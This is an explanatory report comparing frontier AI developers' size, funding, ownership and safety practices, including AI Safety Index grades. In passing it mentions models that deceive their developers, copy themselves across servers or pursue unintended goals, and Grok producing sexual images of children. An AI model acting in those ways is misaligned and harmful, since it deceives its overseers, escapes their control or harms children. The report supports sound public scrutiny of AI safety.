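# Frontier AI developers: how they differ in size, funding and commitment to safety

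## Which companies count as frontier AI developers?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, or that has raised the money to try. A general-purpose model can write software, answer scientific questions and do office work, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. As of December 2026, a few dozen companies fit this description. Some are divisions of very large firms such as Google, Meta and Alibaba. Others, like OpenAI and Anthropic, work almost entirely on AI, and a few are research labs that have never sold anything.

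The same models can also help with harmful work, from breaking into computer systems to making biological weapons, so it matters how careful their developers are. Whether a developer's size, age or wealth is related to how careful it is remains an open question, and answering it requires first deciding which companies to compare.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A developer starts by pre-training a neural network, a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights). The network predicts missing pieces of an enormous body of text, code, images and sound, and training corrects its numbers after each error. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. At this stage the developer also trains the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests.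 *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* describes a typical case. Google pre-trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on web pages, licensed material, user data and machine-generated data, then used reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. The last step is deployment, when a developer opens the model to customers or publishes the weights for anyone to download.

Compute, the computing power used in training, determines how much it costs to become a frontier developer. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter in use, for every word-fragment of data, so a developer who doubles both the model and the data needs four times the compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and, much less certainly, that training xAI's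 Grok 4 (2025) took 5 × 10²⁶. Training on that scale requires a very large number of specialised chips, or the money to rent them. Reflection AI, a lab founded in 2024, pays $150 million a month to rent computing power, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts about new labs.

### Where to draw the line

The most natural way to define frontier developers is by capability. A developer is at the frontier if its best model comes close to the best model anywhere. Observers commonly judge this using scores published by Epoch AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations covering office work, coding,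 science and general knowledge. Its tests are mainly text-based and in English, and it cautions that the result may not apply to every use.

A fixed capability threshold is hard to use because companies cross it so quickly. Until June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model at 51 or above on the Intelligence Index. By mid-July, *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Meta and xAI had joined them in passing 50. Google had not. Its best model ranked tenth in early September (Fortune, 2026), but by the end of that month Google had drawn level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A strict threshold would have excluded Google DeepMind in the summer and included it again in the autumn. The leading model also changes often. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led for roughly a year, and that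 the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. It makes more sense to count any developer that has come near the top within the past year or so.

Changing the test can also change which companies count as frontier developers. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index on October 24. Three days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index with two new tests and three harder or cleaner ones. Kimi scored 46 on that version, and Astra scored 57.

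Training compute gives a clearer boundary, and it appeals to lawmakers partly because a developer can count operations before anyone tests the model. But it groups the companies oddly. Applied to Epoch AI's estimates for models up to the end of 2025, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations includes OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and (on a speculative figure) Alibaba, but excludes DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models used about 4 × 10²⁴. A threshold of 10²⁶ excludes even GPT-5 but includes two Grok models. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 in Epoch AI's data, while Grok 4, released half a year earlier with roughly 86 times the compute, scores 147. As methods improve, later developers can reach a given level of capability with far less compute than the first one used. Secrecy also makes a threshold hard to apply, and Epoch AI has no compute estimate for Gemini 3 Pro or Claude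 Opus 4.5.

The remaining option is to count companies that say they aim to build frontier models and have enough money to try. Of the three definitions, only this one reliably includes labs such as Safe Superintelligence, which has raised billions of dollars and released no model. It is also the loosest. It could include Discovery Loop, founded in August 2026 to automate research, which may end up buying access to frontier models rather than building them, and FutureSearch doubts that it belongs in the category. Still, a definition that requires a strong model will miss a lab during the years when it forms its habits. That is a good reason to count any company that has a model near the top, or that has serious money and a stated intention to build one.

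### The members in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the leading frontier AI developers. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Google's newest model third with 61 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Among the other large American developers, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, compete close to the top. In September, Artificial Analysis ranked only Anthropic and OpenAI models above Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that on one test of long office projects, Meta's Muse Wonder and xAI's Grok 4.7 both beat the Google model that led the overall index at the time. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also train models, but none of them was among the six labs that scored above 50 in July. They influence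 the industry more through the chips and computing power they sell to other developers.

China has both incumbents (developers that belong to a large established company) and start-ups. Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Baidu and the phone maker Xiaomi are incumbents. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) began as start-ups. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes how even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, decided to release some as open-weight.

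Outside the two countries, the best-known developer is Mistral, in France. Its current position is hard to quantify, but in May 2025 its Medium 3 model scored 135 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 12 points below OpenAI's o3 from the month before. Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates also build general-purpose models and have published policies on severe risks, but none of the three was in the July group either.

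The last group is the new research labs, which investors call "neolabs". These are independent companies founded since about 2024 with large funding and few or no products. FutureSearch follows six: Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI, Ineffable Intelligence, AMI Labs and Discovery Loop. Ineffable is building systems that learn from experience instead of human data. AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, rejects the idea that language models lead to human-level AI, so a ranking of language models would not measure its progress. FutureSearch's median forecasts for a first frontier model run from 2031 for Safe Superintelligence to 2039 for AMI Labs, with very wide ranges around both.

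The table shows how far each developer is from the top of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis revised the index between July and October, so these distances are comparable within a row but only roughly comparable between rows.

| Developer | Model and month (2026) | Score | Score to compare | Points behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.5, July | 54 | 60 (first place) | 6 | Artificial Analysis |
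| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3, September | 48 | 53 (first place) | 5 | Artificial Analysis |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8, September | 40 | 53 (first place) | 13 | Artificial Analysis |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | 46 | 58 (first place) | 12 | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash, October | 32 | 58 (first place) | 26 | Artificial Analysis |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, October | 32 | 58 (first place) | 26 | Artificial Analysis |
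| Reflection AI | Beam 1.0, October | 30 | 54 (fifth place) | 24 | FutureSearch |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling, rescored | about 25 | 54 (fifth place) | about 29 | FutureSearch |

Gaps in time are easier to picture than gaps in points, but they depend heavily on method. Epoch AI calculates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and by 8 points. At a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months. The mismatch probably comes from the way analysts measure lag. Developers release models in jumps, so an analyst must match a trailing model to the next leader above it, the next one below it, or a smoothed curve. Each choice gives a different number of months, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Chinese models, open or closed, have lagged by an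 average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. The gap looks smaller on other measures, such as Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best Chinese models 2.7% behind the best American ones in the spring, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

In the October revision of the Intelligence Index, however, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Most of the new index relies on private questions, so part of the change could be because some developers had tuned their models to the public ones. But the gap is among the widest on HLE-Diamond, an expert-level exam that Artificial Analysis does not class as private, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. The best Chinese start-up is months rather than years behind the leaders,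 and its model, Kimi, came first on a coding test in the same index.

### The vocabulary of AI safety

In this field, a severe risk is the chance that a model contributes to harm on a very large scale. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares developers' policies and finds that they most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Some policies also cover models that copy themselves across servers or deceive their developers.

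To find out whether a model poses such a risk, a developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic, for example, ran trials to measure how much access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with biological tasks, and tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. The results matter most when they show that a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger protection. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model above that threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

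A safety framework is a company's published policy containing these thresholds, the tests, and the steps the company will take when a test finds a problem. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR counted twelve companies with one in December 2025. Many frameworks include some form of pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if adequate protection is not ready. A system card, or model card, is a narrower document released with a particular model. It reports the tests the developer ran on that model and the model's known risks.

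Safeguards are the protections on a deployed model: trained refusals, filters, and monitoring of what users do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that at launch the model would help a defender review and patch code but would refuse to write a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI could plan to loosen that rule for selected users within weeks because the model runs on computers under its control. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can study and adapt the model, which benefits research and small businesses. But they can also train the refusals out of it, and the developer can't see them do it or take the model back.

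### What "safety commitment" can mean

People use "commitment to safety" to mean what a developer promises, what it spends on safety, or how its models behave. These don't always match. A company might publish a strict safety framework but assign hardly anyone to carry it out, or it might publish nothing and still release a model that refuses dangerous requests.

Developers' safety promises are the easiest evidence to compare because they are in writing, but they are also the easiest to make. The staff and compute a developer devotes to safety, and the weeks it delays releases for safety work, are better evidence of its priorities, but companies seldom publish comparable figures. Outsiders can also test how models behave, and they don't need the developer's permission if the model is open-weight. Good results need careful interpretation, because a model too weak to help with a biological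 weapon will pass an evaluation for that ability whether or not its developer did any safety work. The developers furthest behind the leaders are the most likely to benefit from this. If a lab has released nothing, as with Safe Superintelligence, outsiders can judge it only on its promises and whatever it discloses about the resources it devotes to safety.

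## How do they differ in size, age, funding and ownership?

Frontier AI developers differ far more in wealth than in the quality of their models. The richest independent lab has about a hundred times as much money as some of the labs trying to catch up. Wealth isn't closely related to age. xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral were all founded in 2023, but one now belongs to a company worth more than a trillion dollars, while another still had fewer than 200 staff two years after its founding.

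The table gives a dated figure for each developer wherever a reasonably firm one exists. The figures come from company filings and announcements, or from press estimates (marked "est."). Many figures for private companies date from 2025, and some of these companies have probably raised more money since. For Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, staff and revenue figures cover the whole group, most of which has nothing to do with training models. Computing capacity is given in the unit the developer disclosed, either money or gigawatts of electrical power (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor).

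| Developer (founded) | Staff | Money raised or market value | Revenue | Computing | Owner or main holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (2010) | Alphabet: about 191,000 (Dec 2025) | Funded by Alphabet | Alphabet: $403bn (2025) | Alphabet: $175–185bn capital spending forecast for 2026 | Alphabet, whose founders hold most votes |
| Meta (2004) | About 79,000 (Dec 2025) | Listed company | $201bn (2025) | $115–135bn capital spending forecast for 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes |
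| Alibaba (1999) | About 124,000 (Mar 2025) | Listed company | About $137bn (year to Mar 2025) | 380bn yuan over three years (Feb 2025 plan) | Widely held |
| xAI (2023) | – | SpaceX: $1.25tn at merger (Feb 2026) | SpaceX: $18.7bn (2025) | Owner also rents capacity to Anthropic | SpaceX, controlled by Elon Musk |
| OpenAI (2015) | About 4,500 (Mar 2026, est.) | $852bn (2026) | Over $20bn a year (rate at end of 2025) | About 1.9 GW (2025) | Non-profit foundation; Microsoft about 27% (Oct 2025) |
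| Anthropic (2021) | About 5,300 (Sept 2026) | $1.1–1.5tn at offer price (Nov 2026) | $33bn (Jan–Sept 2026) | $5.6bn spent in Q2 2026 | Founders hold 50.1% of most votes |
| DeepSeek (2023) | Under 200 (2025, est.) | Round of about 100bn yuan (reported) | – | – | Founder Liang Wenfeng |
| Moonshot (2023) | About 300 (2025, est.) | $4.3bn (Dec 2025, est.) | – | – | Founders and investors, including Alibaba |
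| Z.ai (2019) | About 900 (mid-2025) | About $560m raised in listing (Jan 2026) | About $43m (2024) | – | Listed; holders include state-linked funds |
| Mistral (2023) | – | €11.7bn (Sept 2025) | Over $400m a year (early 2026, est.) | – | Founders and investors; ASML about 11% |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | About 20 (early 2025, est.) | $3bn raised by 2025; $5bn from Nvidia (reported) | No product | – | Founders and investors |
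| Thinking Machines (2025) | About 30 at launch | $2bn raised at $12bn (July 2025) | – | At least 1 GW agreed, from 2027 | Founders and investors |
| Reflection AI (2024) | About 60 (Oct 2025) | $2bn raised at $8bn (Oct 2025) | – | $150m a month in rent (2026) | Founders and investors, including Nvidia |
| Ineffable Intelligence (2025) | – | $1.1bn raised (Apr 2026) | – | – | Founder and investors |
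| AMI Labs (2025) | – | About $1bn raised (Mar 2026) | – | – | Founders and investors |

### Share sales and funding rounds in 2026

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after selling shares at $83 each and raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record in June with $75 billion. Chip and cloud companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic's stock privately, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees. That is more than the two amounts combined, probably because the underwriters also had an option to buy extra shares.

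Estimates of Anthropic's value vary with how shares are counted. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) puts it at $1.5 trillion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares amount to 14.6% of the equity, which implies about 13.3 billion shares in all, worth $1.1 trillion at the offer price. The higher valuation probably includes shares that employees and noteholders have a right to but do not yet own. The share price also fluctuated, reaching $114.99 on the first day, which briefly valued Anthropic at over $2 trillion, and closing at $88.91 on the second.

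*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the figure for the same months of 2025, and that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Under standard accounting rules Anthropic lost $80 billion, but most of this was a paper loss caused by a rise in the value of notes that investors could exchange for shares. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

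OpenAI has put off its own listing. In June it was planning to sell shares as early as the autumn, according to ABC News' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026). By August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, was telling staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. Dina also reports that Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI on revenue at the time and that OpenAI's losses were widening. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. The company's president, Greg Brockman, repeated in November that it expects to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. Until it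 lists, the best guide to its value is the $852 billion valuation given in AP's *AI companies are barrelling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026), which reflects what private investors thought rather than a daily market price.

xAI is no longer an independent lab. SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026, in a merger that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. xAI had lost $6.4 billion from operations the year before, and ABC News reports that some SpaceX investors called the deal a bailout and objected that Musk controlled both sides of it. The merger made xAI an incumbent at the age of three, so any comparison between "young" and "established" developers has to decide where to put it.

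Two reported deals would make smaller developers considerably richer. One is a DeepSeek funding round of about 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion), and the other is a $5 billion investment by Nvidia in Safe Superintelligence. Both figures are less certain than those in stock-market filings, where companies are legally liable for errors.

### How wide the gap is

Anthropic is the best-funded independent lab whose accounts are public. Before the offering it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments by Tully's count. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) gives a figure of more than $134 billion, which includes similar securities. Adding the $117 billion from the offering brings the total to roughly $245 billion. A typical new research lab has raised between $1 billion and $3 billion. Anthropic has about 120 times as much as Reflection AI raised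 in its $2 billion round, and about 30 times as much as Safe Superintelligence, if the Nvidia investment is real and that lab has $8 billion in total.

The gap in spending on computing is much narrower. Anthropic's computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1.9 billion a month, which is about 12 times Reflection's $150 million a month. Anthropic can sustain its spending for longer, because its revenue that quarter was twice its computing cost. A $2 billion round would cover Reflection's computing bill for 13 months and leave nothing for salaries.

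The companies are closer still in money per employee. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), so its $245 billion comes to about $46 million each. Reflection had about 60 people when it raised its $2 billion, or $33 million each. The comparison is rough and the dates don't match, but it suggests that a company can be small without being poor. A new research lab could afford to assign a tenth of its people to safety about as easily as Anthropic could, though that would mean six people at a lab of Reflection's size and 530 at Anthropic.

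No independent lab matches the resources behind Google DeepMind. Alphabet forecasts $175–185 billion in capital spending for 2026, about a hundred times Reflection's yearly bill for rented computing power. Much of the equipment Alphabet buys serves Google Search, YouTube and outside cloud customers, and the company doesn't publish the share that its AI researchers get.

### Where the money comes from, and what investors can demand

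Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers depend on their parent companies' profits, which come mostly from advertising. They never have to persuade an outside investor to fund the next model, and they can survive a bad one. But the parent's executives decide nearly everything, including how many chips the researchers get, which products the model goes into, and when it ships. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of outside experts found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Public shareholders are unlikely to provide such a check, because each parent's founders hold a majority of the votes.

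Selling shares to the public raises a lot of money at once. The company gets nothing from later trades between investors, but a falling price makes its next share sale more expensive and its staff poorer. This matters a lot at Anthropic, whose employees reportedly hold $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The average is about $44 million a person, though the distribution is certainly very uneven. Public shareholders can also demand audited accounts and sue over misleading statements. They can usually vote out the board, but Anthropic has limited that power. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, though they own only 12.6% of the equity, and a trust with no financial stake chooses most of the directors.

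Disclosure rules have already produced one figure that bears on safety. Fried reports that between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's $33 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7–2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think much of it came from distillation, in which a rival queries a model on a huge scale to train its own. Either way, stricter enforcement would cost Anthropic sales, and investors can now see roughly how much. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as an effort to sound like a normal company and to play down both the danger of the technology and how much Anthropic would pay for safety.

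The new research labs rely mainly on venture capital. A venture fund pools money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families, buys part of a young company, and has to return the proceeds within about ten years, so it needs the company to go public or find a buyer. Venture investors typically ask for a board seat, a veto over some major decisions, and priority in getting their money back if the company fails. Their strongest leverage is usually the next funding round. A lab with enough money for 13 months of computing has to show progress within the year, and a safety result is harder to show investors than a benchmark score. Well-known founders can resist some of this pressure, as Safe Superintelligence did when it raised $3 billion without promising a product by any particular date.

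Chip and cloud companies have become some of the largest investors in AI, and their position is the most complicated. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, and Technopolis News reports that Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8% by converting the rest of its notes. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that the two companies also rent Anthropic its chips, resell its models and sell competing AI of their own. Their shares carry no votes, and Fortune (2026) reports that a contract caps Google's stake. Nvidia and Google each agreed to buy $10 billion of the stock in the November private sale, and Broadcom bought about $1 billion. Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with equipment and has offered to lend it money towards the payments, according to Zinner.

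Suppliers have no votes, so their influence comes through contracts. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company has also promised to buy $630 billion of computing by Tully's count, or about $800 billion by Mowshowitz's. Anthropic must pay about 70% of the lower figure, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and well over the cash it has in hand. A supplier with a contract like this can make a long pause in selling models very costly, even without a board seat.

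One of Anthropic's suppliers, SpaceX, owns a direct competitor, xAI. Fried reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX could reach $3.1 billion a month and total $120.5 billion by 2029, and that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore withdraw part of Anthropic's computing at short notice and benefit from weakening a competitor, although it would lose one of its largest customers.

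A founder who pays for a lab personally has none of these obligations. Liang Wenfeng financed DeepSeek from High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang co-founded, and could publish models for free without explaining to anyone how they would earn money. Musk backed xAI with personal wealth and contacts in its early years, though it also raised billions from outside investors. A founder-funded lab's caution depends on the judgement of one person, whom nobody else can overrule. DeepSeek's reported funding round would end that arrangement, or at least add shareholders with their own expectations.

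State-linked funds usually invest to bring jobs to a city, reduce dependence on foreign technology or secure a supplier for public services, rather than to make a quick profit. Hangzhou's city funds put more than 1 billion yuan into Z.ai in 2025, and Mistral's shareholders include Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. Governments can be patient investors with an interest in preventing disasters, but they may also want a national champion to catch up quickly. A government that owns shares in a lab and regulates it has a reason to avoid rules that would slow the lab down.

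### How much goes to safety

Anthropic's costs are now public in some detail, including $3.15 billion for personnel in the first half of 2026. But that total doesn't separate spending on researchers who test for biological risks from spending on salespeople.

The most systematic attempt to collect this information is a survey that the Future of Life Institute sends to the companies in its AI Safety Index, with nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey for the Summer 2026 edition, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Money doesn't explain the split, since Alibaba and SpaceX easily have the staff to respond, and Z.ai is among the smallest companies in the index. The index includes none of the new research labs, so outsiders lack even this information about them.

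The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, even though the money xAI lost in 2025 would have paid for a very large one. At Alibaba, safety work is split between a group within the Qwen model team and the company's security department. Counting only the Qwen group would give a much lower number of safety staff than counting both, and either count would be valid.

OpenAI is the only major developer to have promised a specific share of its computing to safety. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the capacity it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received the promised share. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, safety's share of its computing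 could have fallen as total capacity grew, because the pledge covered only capacity secured by July 2023. OpenAI's capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to figures that Friar published in January 2026. If OpenAI had secured roughly 0.2 gigawatts at the time of the pledge, the promised fifth was 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of its capacity two years later.

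Staff counts raise a similar problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company had gone from about 30 people working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI to about 16. His count left out people who handled misuse, security and everyday model behaviour, who would have made the total much larger. Companies have an obvious reason to include these people in their counts, and critics have an obvious reason to leave them out.

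Some work doesn't fit either definition neatly. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. A researcher who studies a network's inner workings may find signs of deception or a way to make the next model better. Safety filters use computing power every time a customer sends a message, so their cost rises with sales, even if the developer does no new safety research. A lab with no customers wouldn't have this cost, so it would look less committed to safety if filters counted as safety spending.

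The percentage of staff who work on safety also depends on who else the developer employs. Anthropic's 5,300 employees include sales, legal and finance staff, while nearly everyone at a new research lab does research, so the same number of safety researchers per model would give very different percentages. A percentage also doesn't show whether a developer has enough people for tasks that need a minimum number. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes biologists, software engineers and secure facilities, whether the developer has 60 employees or 5,000. It would be more useful for developers to disclose how many people worked on each specific task, such as dangerous-capability evaluations or the security of model weights, how much computing they used and what authority they had to delay a release.

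## How do their safety practices and disclosures compare?

Developers don't publish comparable figures for safety staff or spending, so outsiders mostly compare their documents, test results and answers to questionnaires. The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades leading developers twice a year. In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored well ahead of the rest. Alibaba and SpaceX's xAI finished near the bottom despite their wealth, close to the much smaller DeepSeek.

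### The AI Safety Index

The Index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators, each of which describes a practice or a result, such as paying outsiders to find flaws in a model. The Institute sorts the indicators into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company runs on its current best model.
- Current harms (9) covers how models behave on safety tests, along with privacy, military work and past incidents.
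- Safety frameworks (4) covers the quality of a company's published policy on severe risks.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers technical disclosure, voluntary pledges and lobbying.

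Seven experts in machine learning and AI policy graded the evidence the Institute had collected up to June 3, 2026. They used American school grades, from A+ (4.3) to F (0).

| Developer | Score | Grade (Winter 2025) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
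| OpenAI | 2.28 | C (C+) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ (D) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- (D) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F (D) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F (D) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F (not graded) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

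The numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades, because the Institute appears to round down. A D- starts at 0.7, so xAI fails with 0.65. If the Institute rounded to the nearest grade, Mistral would be the only company to fail and Anthropic would get a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the scorecard but a C+ elsewhere in the same report. The largest gap between consecutive scores is the 0.69 points between Google DeepMind and Meta.

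Governance has the widest range of grades of any domain, from Anthropic's B to an F for Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is also largest here, at a full letter grade. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.

The grades for current harms differ from the overall ranking. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C-, ahead of Meta's D-. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and none of the four sets of safety tests the Institute used had results for Meta's new model, Muse Spark. Reviewers also faulted OpenAI and Google DeepMind for lawsuits over users' self-harm and deaths. These grades are probably biased against large developers, because a company with hundreds of millions of users will have more incidents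 and lawsuits than a small one whose models are equally safe.

The companies' grades differ more on risk assessment. The three leaders all got a C+, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F because they had published almost nothing to assess. Some of the missing practices are inexpensive. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta offer maximum rewards of between $20,000 and $35,000 to outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems, though they define the flaws differently. The Institute found no such scheme at any of the four companies that got an F.

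The highest grade any company received for existential safety was a D+. Reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy for controlling highly advanced AI, and gave them credit mainly for publishing research and supporting outside researchers.

### What changed after Winter 2025

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the Index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Z.ai and DeepSeek also lost ground, and Mistral entered in last place. Reviewers credited Meta with running more internal and external evaluations, and noticed a change in its attitude towards severe risks after a leadership reshuffle. Meta was already very large in 2025, so growth can't explain its improvement.

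Part of xAI's fall may come from changes in the Index. The Institute added two indicators to the current-harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Reviewers gave xAI an F in that domain, citing reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. The new incident indicator made such reports more prominent than they would have been six months earlier. The panel also gained one new member, and for the first time xAI did not return the Institute's survey. But xAI's testing also had real gaps. For example, it published no results on whether its model could automate AI research.

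Reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pause commitments. These companies' top rankings therefore show only that they did better than the other five.

### How reviewers turn evidence into a grade

For the indicator on external safety testing, for example, Institute staff first specify that they are looking for independent experts who can test a model before its release, with enough access to find problems and enough freedom to publish them. They then fill in a sheet with one column per company, using system cards, other public documents and survey answers. The sheet also summarises relevant laws so reviewers know what each company is already required to do.

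OpenAI's column for GPT-5.5 lists five outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. They tested for hacking ability, biological knowledge and deception. OpenAI gave outside testers up to three weeks of continuous access, and some could use a version of the model without its trained refusals. However, the testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the model's release, and they finished after OpenAI's staff had already been using the model widely for some time.

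The only outside tester listed for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 is the UK institute, which tested the model's hacking ability and looked for signs that it would pursue goals its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind named three outside testers and Meta named eight. Meta's testers finished before the company put the model into broad internal use. xAI's system card didn't specify any external testing. Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned none, and the Institute's staff found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

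Each reviewer gives one letter grade for the whole risk-assessment domain, based on this indicator and five others, and decides how much weight to give each. On the Institute's scale, a C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

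This explains how Anthropic, with one external tester, could get the same C+ as OpenAI, which had five. A reviewer could weigh OpenAI's wider range of testers against Anthropic's stronger internal tests for deception and automated research. OpenAI still had the highest score in the domain before rounding.

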